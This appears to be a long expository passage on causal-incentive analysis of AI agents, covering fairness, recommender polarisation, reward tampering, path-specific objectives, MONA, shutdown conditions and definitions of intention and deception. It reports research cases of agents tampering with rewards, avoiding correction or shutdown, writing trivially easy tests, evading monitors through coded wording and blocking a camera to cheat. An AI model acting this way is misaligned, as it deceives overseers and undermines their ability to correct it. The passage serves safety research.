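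Everitt and colleagues propose to fix this by hiding the high school from the predictor. No directed path then leads from race to the prediction, so race can have no response incentive. In the numerical example, the best policy is now to predict "high" for everyone, and accuracy falls from 70 to 60 per cent. Race also acquires value of information, because a predictor with access to it would do best to predict "high" for the first group and "low" for the second, raising accuracy to 66 per cent. Everitt and colleagues warn that the predictor could gain this access without anyone supplying race as an input, because something else it sees may be correlated with race. The fix therefore works only while the remaining inputs are uncorrelated with race.

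Some effects of a sensitive attribute may be fair, and some later definitions of unfairness count only the effects along particular paths. Carey describes Silvia Chiappa's discussion of admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower acceptance rate than men because they more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Chiappa argued that this effect was not unfair from the college's perspective, because the applicants had freely chosen their departments. The response incentive theorem does not help decide which effects are unfair, since it treats an effect through the high school like any other.

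### Value of control

A variable X has positive value of control if the agent could do better by also choosing the rule that sets X. Formally, the highest expected utility over all policies must be lower than the highest over all combinations of a policy π and a new rule g for X:

max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U under g].

The new rule is a soft intervention and can use only the inputs that X already has. In Carey's coin game, a player who cannot see the coin but can choose how it lands will always set it to heads and guess heads. The value of control is 0.5, the same as the value of seeing the coin.

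The graph admits positive value of control for X if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node. The earlier test, from 1986, required only that X lead to a utility node in the original graph. Gender leads to accuracy through the predicted grade, so it passes the earlier test. But an optimal predictor can ignore gender and would not benefit from controlling it, so gender fails the new test. The high school passes both tests. If the predictor could send every applicant to the first school, its accuracy would rise from 70 to 80 per cent, because the grades from that school are easier to predict.

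The recommender would benefit from controlling opinions directly. If it could polarise everyone, its expected clicks would rise from 0.52 to 0.7 in case A, where it would show the plain post, and from 0.72 to 0.8 in case B, where it would show the polarising post. Ensuring that no user was steadfast would also add 0.08 expected clicks in both cases. The recommender has no way to change whether users are steadfast, but this doesn't affect the value of control.

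### Instrumental control incentives

The instrumental control incentive restricts attention to effects that the agent's decision can actually have. Its definition uses a nested counterfactual. Let o be what the agent has observed, and let U(X_d) be the utility when the agent acts as it actually does but X takes the value it would have had under decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, given o, if for every optimal policy there is a decision d such that

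E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

For the recommender, X is the user's opinion O and d is the plain post. In both cases, the only optimal policy is to show the polarising post. If the recommender still showed that post but the user's opinion were what the plain post would have produced, expected clicks would fall from 0.52 to 0.24 in case A and from 0.72 to 0.44 in case B. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion in both cases.

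The incentive can depend on what the agent observes. Suppose that in case A the recommender can see from the reading history which users are steadfast. There is no incentive for a steadfast user, because neither post affects her opinion. For anyone else, the best choice is the polarising post, which is clicked with probability 0.6. If these users' opinions stayed as they would have been after the plain post, one in eight of them would be polarised and the click probability would be only 0.25, so the incentive is present for them.

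The graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. If there is no such path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility, so replacing X with X_d leaves the utility unchanged. If there is one, Everitt and colleagues build a model in which every variable on the path copies the one before it, so the utility equals the decision. The agent chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1, but it would get 0 if X took the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0.

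In the grade graph, the prediction affects only accuracy, so there is no instrumental control incentive on race, the school or the student's education. The following table gives the results of all four tests. "Yes" means that the graph admits the incentive.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | No | No | No | No |
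| Race | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| High school | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Education | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Race, if the predictor cannot see the school | Yes | No | Yes | No |

An agent has no instrumental control incentive on side effects that do not affect its utility. Suppose opinions had no effect on clicks, and users clicked on the polarising post with probability 0.4 and on the plain one with probability 0.3. The recommender would still show the polarising post and polarise eight users in ten, but it would have no instrumental control incentive on their opinions.

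The definition covers effects that reduce the utility, because it requires only that the two expectations differ. Suppose that polarised users click less, so that U = 0.3 + 0.2·D − 0.1·O. The polarising post gets 0.42 expected clicks and the plain one 0.29, so the recommender shows the polarising post. If it could show that post but leave opinions as the plain post would have left them, it would get 0.49. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on opinions, even though polarising people reduces its clicks. This result fits the informal gloss given by Everitt and colleagues, who ask whether an agent's choice of effect on X would matter if it could make that choice separately from its other effects. Here it would, because the recommender would choose to polarise fewer people.

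So this incentive can be present even when the agent did not act for the sake of the effect. It is present in case A, where the recommender would not show the polarising post without the effect, and also in case B, where it would.

### How far the tests can be trusted

All these results concern optimal policies. A predictor trained on only a few students' records might find a chance association between gender and grades and use it, even though the graph rules out a response incentive on gender. Carey argues that the assumption of optimality suits AI systems better than people, because designers usually train AI systems to pursue an explicit objective. This seems reasonable for a well-trained system in familiar conditions, but the analyst still has to judge how close to optimal a given system is.

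The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. In case A it admits both the value of information about steadfastness, worth 0.02 clicks per user, and the incentive on opinions, worth 0.28. Carey points out that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph admits it. He suggests that a proof might follow the earlier one about d-separation, which showed that open paths nearly always produce dependence. Without such a proof, it is hard to say how worried a designer should be when a graph admits an unwanted incentive.

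The analyst also has to know the graph. Everitt and colleagues reply that designers often know the causal relationships because they chose them, for example by deciding what the system observes and what it is rewarded for. Those choices determine the arrows into the decision and the utility, but not the ones between race, schools and education. Carey thinks the tests are most useful when experts know which variables affect which but not by how much. With less knowledge, they can't draw the graph, and with abundant experimental data they may be able to measure fairness or safety directly. Some causal knowledge seems unavoidable in any case. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, mention a result that some incentives can only be inferred from a causal model.

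### Several decisions

The theorems above apply to diagrams with one decision, which can represent a prediction, a choice of action with an immediate reward, or the choice of a whole policy for a longer task. But if the diagram shows each step of a longer task as a separate decision, the incentives at one decision can depend on what the agent does at the others.

Carey illustrates this with a combination lock that opens on 9, 9. The agent chooses the two digits in separate decisions and gets a utility of 1 if the lock opens. The second decision has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit if the first decision sets 9, but not if it sets 8, because the lock then stays shut whatever the second digit is. The analyst therefore has to specify which policies to assume at the other decisions. Carey defines four versions of each incentive, depending on whether it must be present under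 all policies, all optimal policies, at least one optimal policy or at least one policy. The incentive on the second digit is present under all optimal policies, since these all set the first digit to 9, but not under all policies.

The single-decision tests can still be applied to one decision at a time by treating the others as ordinary chance variables. Carey shows that if a test rules out a response incentive or an instrumental control incentive, none of the four versions of that incentive is present at that decision. If the test does not rule the incentive out, only the weakest version is guaranteed, which requires just one policy of any kind in some model with that graph.

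In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022), Chris van Merwijk and colleagues gave the first complete test for value of information in diagrams with several decisions. They proved that a test Nilsson and Lauritzen had published in 2000 could not be improved using the graph alone. The proof transforms diagrams while preserving their structure and tracks how information and control flow along collections of paths.

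Their result applies to soluble diagrams. In the simplest of these, the agent has perfect recall, meaning that at each decision it knows everything it observed and chose earlier. Solubility is a weaker condition, under which the agent may forget things that are no longer useful. An analyst can solve a soluble diagram by working backwards, finding the best rule for the last decision first and then for the one before it.

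This method fails if the best choice for each of two decisions depends on the other's policy, because then there is no last decision to start from. For example, two recommenders with a shared goal might choose posts for the same page at the same moment, without seeing each other's choices. Researchers have no complete test for insoluble diagrams like this one. Carey's thesis makes progress towards one by showing that, in many graphs where the strongest existing test cannot rule out that an observation matters, it does matter in at least one model.

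## Redesigning objectives to remove an incentive

When a causal influence diagram admits an unwanted incentive, designers can try to remove it by changing the agent's objective. If the diagram is correct and the new objective leaves no directed path from the decision through a variable to a utility node, even a far more capable agent will have no instrumental control incentive on that variable.

### Reward tampering

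In reinforcement learning, a program called the reward function uses information about the world to score what the agent does. People may also correct this program when they notice mistakes. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) ask when an agent has reason to interfere with this process. The agent might rewrite the reward function, avoid being corrected, or feed the function false information. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car discovers a bug that makes its GPS report that it has arrived, and stops driving.

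Their main example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

R = θ₁ × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ₂ × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so they intend the reward to be θ₁ = 1 for diamonds and θ₂ = −1 for rocks. By mistake, the program starts by rewarding rocks instead. A user standing on one square will correct both numbers if the agent passes by, but the agent can also flip either number by stepping on another square. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent does best by setting both numbers to 1 and collecting everything.

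The designers want the agent's action to earn reward only through the positions of the rocks and diamonds, but the graph also contains a path from the action through the later reward function to the later reward. One remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is for the agent to judge all future states by its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing directly by rewriting the function.

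A longer path can remain, because a changed reward function would change the agent's later actions, and those actions affect the rocks and diamonds. An agent that plans with this in mind has reason to protect its current reward function. On the grid, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. Designers can remove this path too by making the agent plan as if its current function will govern its later choices. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or to flip the numbers, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

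The result depends on certain arrows being absent from the graph. For example, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people could inspect the function, the agent might gain by changing it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. Everitt and colleagues point out that such assumptions are easy to miss without a causal model.

Another remedy defines the reward by what the user intends and treats the user's feedback as evidence about it. The agent cannot change those intentions in the model, so its only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. That incentive may still be dangerous, since an agent could learn a lot by forcibly interrogating the user. The designers also have to specify how feedback relates to intentions, and if they get this wrong, the agent may ignore a valid correction. They can avoid that task by using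 the reward function that the user would have settled on if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy.

An agent can still feed false observations to a correct reward function, for example by taping a picture of a diamond to its camera. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues recommend computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, because an agent that has taped up a picture knows there is no diamond behind it. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent has no reason to corrupt them.

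### Path-specific objectives

Several of these remedies replace a variable the agent can influence with the value it would have had without that influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They designed it for "delicate" parts of the world, which are vulnerable to deliberate manipulation and hard to write a good reward for. A person's political beliefs may be an example, since there may be no ethically acceptable way to rank them.

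The designers choose a default action and work out what the delicate variable would have been after it. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected utility, calculated as if the delicate variable had that default value. For the recommender, the default is the plain post and the delicate variable is the user's opinion, so the objective is

maximise over d: E[U when D = d and O = O₀].

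This is the nested counterfactual from the discussion of the lecturer, now used as the agent's objective. The agent's choice cannot affect O₀, so no path runs from the choice through opinion to the new objective, and the instrumental control incentive disappears.

On the earlier figures, the recommender now shows the plain post in case A (0.34 against 0.24). Actual clicks fall by 0.18 per user, but far fewer users become polarised. In case B, it still shows the polarising post (0.44 against 0.34).

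Impact measures instead leave the effect in the objective and subtract a penalty for it. Farquhar and colleagues contrast their method with two such proposals from 2020, one by Alexander Turner and colleagues and one by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues. In a simple version, the recommender loses 0.6 for each user whose opinion differs from what it would have been after the plain post. The polarising post changes seven opinions in ten, so its penalty averages 0.42 per user.

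| Objective | Case A, plain | Case A, polarising | Case B, plain | Case B, polarising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected clicks | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Clicks with opinion fixed at O₀ | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Expected clicks minus the penalty | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

With the penalty, the recommender shows the plain post in both cases. But the designers have to choose the penalty's size, and in case B the recommender would still show the polarising post if the penalty were below about 0.54. The penalty also gives the recommender a new incentive to control opinions, because a path still runs from the post through opinion to the objective. If the penalty covered changes from any source, a more capable recommender would have an incentive to counteract the persuasive relative who polarised a user in the earlier example.

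The choice of default action does not change the ranking of posts in this example. Opinion and the post's own appeal contribute separately to clicks, so the ranking is the same whatever value opinion is fixed at. In other cases the ranking can depend on the default, and measures of harm have the same problem.

In tasks with many steps, designers must also predict how the delicate variable would have developed. They can simulate a harmless policy, model how the variable usually changes, or freeze it at its present value. *Agent Incentives* gives an example of freezing, in which a recommender is rewarded for clicks predicted from the user's original opinions. Except for effects one step ahead, experiments cannot measure the quantities that path-specific objectives require, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

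A small example shows how such an agent behaves. A long path to an ice cream gives a reward of 1. A short path would give 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10. An agent that calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long path. Farquhar and colleagues then gave this agent a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. They consider this acceptable in many cases, because the agent adapts to the change without deliberately causing it.

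### When the harm is a side effect

In case B, the path-specific recommender polarises as many users as the original one did, but it would respond differently to other options. Suppose a third post would polarise every user but had only half the appeal of the polarising post, adding 0.05 to the click probability instead of 0.1. The original recommender would choose it, because expected clicks would rise from 0.72 to 0.75, but the path-specific recommender would reject it, because its score would fall from 0.44 to 0.39. The new objective therefore stops the recommender from giving up anything else to increase polarisation, but the recommender can still polarise users as a side effect of showing an appealing post.

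*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, under its definition of intention, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. By that test, the path-specific recommender does not intend to polarise anyone. This lack of intent may matter to someone assigning blame, but it does not change the recommender's effect on the user's opinions.

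Removing an incentive can make matters worse if the incentive was a reason to avoid the harm. Suppose polarised users click much less, so that U = 0.4 + 0.2·D − 0.4·O. The plain post now gets 0.36 expected clicks and the polarising one 0.28, so an ordinary recommender shows the plain post. The path-specific recommender holds opinion fixed at O₀, which gives the polarising post a score of 0.56 and the plain one 0.36. Because it leaves out the clicks lost to polarisation, it shows the polarising post and polarises eight users in ten.

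Farquhar and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring the delicate variable to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to have bad effects on it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. They concede that stability is hard to prove, and note that several earlier methods relied on it implicitly.

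The researchers' own simulation was unstable. A population of neural networks recommended articles to ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever they saw. Every so often, copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst. In the path-specific versions, the researchers computed these scores as if the networks had not influenced users' preferences. Over 100 runs, this slowed but did not stop the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they showed people the same topics more often. The method removed the networks' incentive to change preferences, but any recommender that served users well would still have changed them.

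### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

In longer tasks, designers may not know which variables are delicate. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the incentive to influence anything that matters only for later rewards. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action partly for the rewards that come after it, so an agent can learn to set up a later success that nobody wanted. MONA trains each action only on

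r = rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

The graph for an ordinary agent contains paths from each action through all later states to all later rewards. Under MONA, later rewards are not utility nodes for the present action, and Farquhar and colleagues prove from this that the agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards. It still has a control incentive on the immediate state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, so it may have reason to mislead the overseer about a single action. Because these immediate incentives remain, MONA would help with the recommender if the extra clicks from changing a user's opinion came in later sessions, but not if a post changed the opinion and won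 the click in the same step.

MONA was tested in three settings, the first two using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. An automated judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. It earned higher rewards than under MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests. The pattern appeared across ten training runs for each method.

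In another setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers designed the task so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to evade the monitor by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance dropped sharply, which showed that nationality was affecting its decisions. The same change made little difference to the MONA model, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

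The last setting was a grid where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. The agent did the task as intended with a planning horizon of one step, but learned to block the camera with longer horizons. With noise added to the overseer's judgements, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without cheating.

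MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. A variant of the loan experiment based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading the rewritten text. The model soon learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of the text. Approval therefore has to rest on whether the overseer thinks an action is a good idea, not on what happens when someone tries it.

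This restriction may keep an agent from learning excellent moves, because the overseer may fail to see their point. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which at first baffled expert players. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought people could usually detect and correct those systems' cheating. MONA also does not guarantee good behaviour, since an agent may still cheat by luck, in a single step, or because of goals it acquired in some other way.

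Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tests a trained model as the source of approval on the camera grid. For comparison, he uses the MONA researchers' released results for a neural-network agent rather than repeating their training. In those results, the ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 per cent of cases, while the MONA agent never did so and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. In his own experiments, approval was the predicted chance of intended behaviour minus the predicted chance of cheating. His best agent also never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of his results come from single runs. Heath acknowledges that an agent that rarely finishes the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the experiment does not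 yet show whether learned approval is safe.

### Conditions for human control

Designers could make sure that people can stop the agent, instead of removing each bad incentive in advance. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) work out what this would take, using the example of a chatbot rewarded in training for keeping people talking. The chatbot might steer the conversation so that the user does not ask it to stop, or open a new chat window after being asked to stop.

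Let H = 0 mean that the human requests shutdown, and S = 0 that the system, along with any other agents it has created, shuts down. U is the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. Carey and Everitt set three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The system would shut down if the human requested it, even in situations where she makes no request.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, she would be better off in expectation if the system shut down.
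- Caution: E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down would not leave the human below the neutral level on average.

Together, vigilance, obedience and caution guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient system complies. The system therefore does at least as well as one that always shuts down. Caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0.

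An example with made-up numbers shows why each condition is necessary. Suppose half the chatbot's users gain 1 from further conversation, the other half lose 3, and shutdown is worth 0. If users know which group they are in and the chatbot obeys requests to shut down, users gain 0.5 on average. If it ignores those requests, or charms users into not making them, they lose 1 on average. They also lose 1 on average if the chatbot has made them so dependent on it that each would lose 5 from shutdown. Even vigilant users would then accept a loss of 3 rather than request shutdown, so the chatbot's obedience would not help them.

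Obedience assumes nothing about how wise the human is, but it does require a clear definition of shutdown, because simply cutting power to a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous. Caution depends on what is good for the human but not on what she does. Vigilance assumes the most about her behaviour, because she must request shutdown whenever the evidence available to her favours it. She need not be rational in other respects, and she would still be vigilant if she always requested shutdown, although the system would then be of little use to her.

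Carey and Everitt also consider a chatbot that manipulates and disobeys the user, but works out what she wants and shuts down whenever that would be best. It benefits the user as long as her values stay the same. If she came to care only about being obeyed, her expected utility would be −1, whereas shutdown would have given her 0. They prove that being obedient and ensuring vigilance are together necessary and sufficient for a system to remain at least as good as shutdown under every change in the human's values and behaviour that preserves her vigilance. Caution is not needed, because the comparison is only with shutdown and not with the neutral level.

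A path-specific objective can meet some of these conditions. Under causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, the agent maximises

E[task reward | do(H = 1)] + E[shutdown reward | do(H = 0)].

Because both terms fix the request from outside, the agent has no reason to influence it, though it does have reason to remain able to shut down. It also has no reason to warn the human of a danger she has overlooked. To guarantee control, Carey and Everitt must assume that an agent indifferent to her request will leave her vigilant. The agent may fail to inform her without trying to keep her ignorant, just as the recommender in case B polarises users without trying to.

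Carey and Everitt therefore propose imposing the three conditions directly, as constraints on whatever else the agent maximises. But vigilance and caution are both defined by the human's true utility. If designers could write that down, they could have the agent maximise it and would have much less need for a way to shut it down. Carey and Everitt hope that approximations will be enough. Impact measures could encourage caution by favouring small or reversible effects, and AI advisers that debate a plan's merits could help people stay vigilant. It is an open question how close such methods come to meeting the strict conditions.

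Even a system that met all three conditions could manipulate people in other ways. It might cure cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would let it continue if the benefits were large enough. Under an earlier, informal definition by Nate Soares and colleagues, a correctable system must not attempt to manipulate its programmers. Carey and Everitt chose conditions on behaviour because people can test them without looking inside the system. They note that formalising "attempt" would probably require a definition of intention.

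## Intention: the means to a goal and its side effects

The recommender has an instrumental control incentive on users' opinions in both case A and case B. In case B, however, it would show the polarising post even if the post swayed nobody, so the incentive does not explain that choice. The incentive is a feature of the decision problem and is common to every agent that solves the problem optimally, while an intention is a particular agent's reason for a particular choice.

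### What an agent intends

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) separates intending an action from intending its effects. An agent intends an action it performs if it could have done something else and expected no alternative to give more utility. Someone having an epileptic seizure has no alternative, so they do not intend the seizure. The utility condition deals with an old puzzle about a man named Louis, who was driving to his uncle's house to murder him. Louis became so agitated that he lost control of the car and killed a pedestrian, who turned out to be his uncle. He had no reason to think the pedestrian was his uncle and would have preferred not to hit anyone, so he did not intend to run him over.

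Roughly, an agent intends an effect if it would not have bothered to act had the effect been certain to happen anyway. To make this exact, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the action a with a reference set of alternatives, using the agent's own probabilities and utilities. The agent intends to affect a variable if the variable belongs to some set X that meets two conditions:

- If someone guaranteed the variables in X the values that a gives them, at least one alternative would be as good as a or better.
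- Leaving any variables out of X would destroy this property.

The first condition can be written as

E[u under a] ≤ max over a′ of E[u under a′, with X = Xₐ],

where u is the agent's utility, a′ ranges over the reference set and Xₐ is the value X would have had under a. This is another nested counterfactual. The instrumental control incentive keeps the agent's action and swaps in the effect of an alternative, whereas this definition keeps the effect and swaps in an alternative action.

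In another example, Louis can plant a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Louis gains 100 units of utility if Rufus dies and nothing if Sibella does. Suppose he is sure he will not go to jail. If Rufus were going to die anyway, leaving the bomb at home would be worth 100, as much as planting it, so Louis intends to kill Rufus. If only Sibella were going to die anyway, leaving it at home would be worth nothing, so her death is a side effect. Guaranteeing both deaths would also remove his reason to plant the bomb, but the second condition excludes the set containing both because guaranteeing Rufus's death is enough by itself.

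Suppose Louis gains 50 from each death. If Rufus were certain to die, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were certain to die, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. A cruder test that considered one effect at a time would therefore imply that he intended neither death. Under the definition he intends both, because staying at home would be as good for him as planting the bomb only if both deaths were guaranteed.

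The definition also gives the usual answer in the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless an agent pulls a lever, which sends it down a side track where it will kill one man. The agent would still pull the lever to save the five if the man were going to die anyway, but would have no reason to pull it if the five were safe anyway. The agent therefore intends to save the five but not to kill the man.

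### Which alternatives to compare

Daniel, a philanthropist, values each school and each clinic he supports at 1. One programme would support 5 schools and 4 clinics, and another would support 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each costs him 1 in overhead, so the first is worth 8 and the second is worth 6. Doing nothing is worth 0. He chooses the first, and it seems natural to say he intends to help both schools and clinics.

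The definition gives a different answer if the reference set includes the other programme. With 5 schools guaranteed, that programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, which is more than the 8 from Daniel's choice. Guaranteeing the schools is therefore enough to make the alternative better, so Daniel does not intend to help clinics. If the only alternative is doing nothing, guaranteeing the schools makes doing nothing worth 5, and guaranteeing the clinics makes it worth 4. Only guaranteeing both, for a total of 9, makes it better than his choice, so he intends both.

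Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let the reference set vary. They suggest it will often contain a default action, and sometimes also what society regards as the moral choice. In one of their examples, someone saves one stranger instead of two because saving the two would ruin his new shoes. Compared with doing nothing, he intends only to save a life. If the reference set also includes saving the two, he also intends to protect his shoes. These choices seem sensible, but observers who use different reference sets can disagree about what an agent intended even when they agree about everything it believed and wanted.

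### The recommender's reasons

The recommender's action is showing the polarising post, and the alternative is showing the plain one. If opinions were guaranteed to be what the polarising post would make them, the plain post would get 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62 expected clicks.

| Expected clicks | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Polarising post | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Plain post | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Plain post, with the opinions the polarising post would produce | 0.62 | 0.62 |
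| Polarising post, with the opinions the plain post would produce | 0.24 | 0.44 |

In case A, 0.62 is greater than 0.52, so the recommender intends to affect opinions. In case B, 0.62 is less than 0.72, so polarising users is a side effect. The last row gives the figures for the instrumental control incentive.

The verdict in case B depends on the alternatives, as it did for Daniel. Suppose the recommender also had a funny post that polarised no more users than the plain one but added 0.2 to the click probability. The funny post would get 0.54 expected clicks, so the recommender would still prefer the polarising post. But with opinions guaranteed, the funny post would get 0.82. The recommender would be passing over a more appealing post because it polarises fewer people, so under the definition it would intend to polarise users.

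### Which variables to include

In a variant of the trolley problem called the loop, the side track rejoins the main track, and the trolley stops short of the five only because it hits the man. People typically judge pulling the lever less permissible here than in the standard problem. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him, because a guaranteed collision would stop the trolley by itself. If the model has a single variable for both, the agent intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate if the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

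In another example, a student studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. She values both, but guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job, so the grades are enough and she does not intend to get the job. If the model includes a separate variable for the sense of accomplishment that the grades bring, she intends to get both the grades and the job.

The recommender has the same problem. Its graph has no variable for the post's own appeal, which enters the equation for clicks directly through D. If a modeller adds one, then in case B guaranteeing the polarising post's appeal raises the plain post to 0.44, guaranteeing opinions raises it to 0.62, and guaranteeing both raises it to 0.72, equal to the polarising post. Both are needed, so the recommender now intends to polarise users, just as Louis intended both deaths. In case A the result does not change, because opinions are still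 enough. Polarisation in case B is therefore a side effect only in the simpler graph, and the definition does not specify which graph to use.

### Intending an outcome on a particular occasion

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value that the variable takes. A doctor who performs a risky operation for lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the doctor did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends a particular value only if it considers that value possible and no other possible value would give it more expected utility. They concede that this condition works poorly when outcomes are uncertain. For example, someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the top prize but hardly intends to, and might be happy with a smaller one.

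In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Francis Rhys Ward, Matt MacDermott and colleagues point out two worse consequences of the 2018 definition. An agent can intend an outcome it cannot influence, and it can fail to intend the outcome it was working towards. They imagine a recommender that shows addictive videos to keep people watching. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender its best result but has nothing to do with its choice of video. Under the definition, the recommender intends the watching that happens while users are asleep, but not the watching that happens while they are awake.

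The revised definition specifies which outcomes the agent intends in which settings of the background variables. The guarantee can apply in some settings and not others, and both the set of variables and the set of settings must be as small as possible. An outcome that would have happened anyway adds nothing to the guarantee, so it does not count as intended.

In case A, guaranteeing polarisation for a single value of E from 2 to 8 adds 0.04 to the plain post's expected clicks. The plain post starts at 0.34 and has to reach 0.52, so polarisation must be guaranteed for five of these seven values. Any five are enough, so all seven count as settings in which the recommender intentionally polarises the user. E = 1 does not count, because the plain post would also polarise a user with E = 1. The recommender therefore intentionally polarised the user with E = 5 but not the one with E = 1, although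 it could not tell them apart.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model. The agent also intends the necessary means to its goal. In their example, a robot that must resist being switched off to fetch coffee intends to stay on. But the revised definition still requires the set to be as small as possible, so its results for the student and the post's appeal are unchanged.

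Intention and the instrumental control incentive have the same graphical test, so an analyst who has only the graph cannot tell an intended effect from a useful side effect.

### Deception

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the 2023 definition of deception by Ward and other colleagues, which uses intention. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T has a false belief about the proposition, and S does not believe it. Here, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition was false.

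In the war game, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gains 2 if T does not attack, and gains 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In one equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats.

Always defending is worth 2.9 to S on average, and defending only when strong is worth 2.8. If T were certain not to attack, defending only when strong would be worth 3, which is more than always defending, so S intends T's decision not to attack. When S is weak, T wrongly acts as though S were strong, and S does not believe that it is strong, since it would defend either way. All three conditions hold, so S deceives T.

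Because the definition of deception requires intention, it excludes misleading someone by accident, as *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) notes. It also allows honest influence. Training S with a path-specific objective prevented deception in the war game by removing S's reason to influence T at all. In another game, where S could gain only by influencing T's bet, the same method left S with nothing to learn. Sahbane and colleagues also tried checking each candidate policy against the definition and rejecting the deceptive ones, which produced the best honest policy in both games. Both games were small enough for a program to check every possible situation.

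### Testing for intention

Applying these definitions directly requires knowing what the agent believes and values. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues also propose a behavioural version, in which an experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that this version agrees with the belief-based definition if the agent would choose optimally under every intervention and would switch to the alternative when two policies are equally good. A recommender that could still adapt would switch to the plain post in case A but not in case B. One frozen after training would not switch in either case, so the test would miss its intention in case A.

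Researchers applied the test to programs trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. One program had always found the coin at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it kept heading for the far end, so getting the coin did not fully explain its behaviour. A program trained with coins in various places did change course, which suggests that it intended to get the coin.

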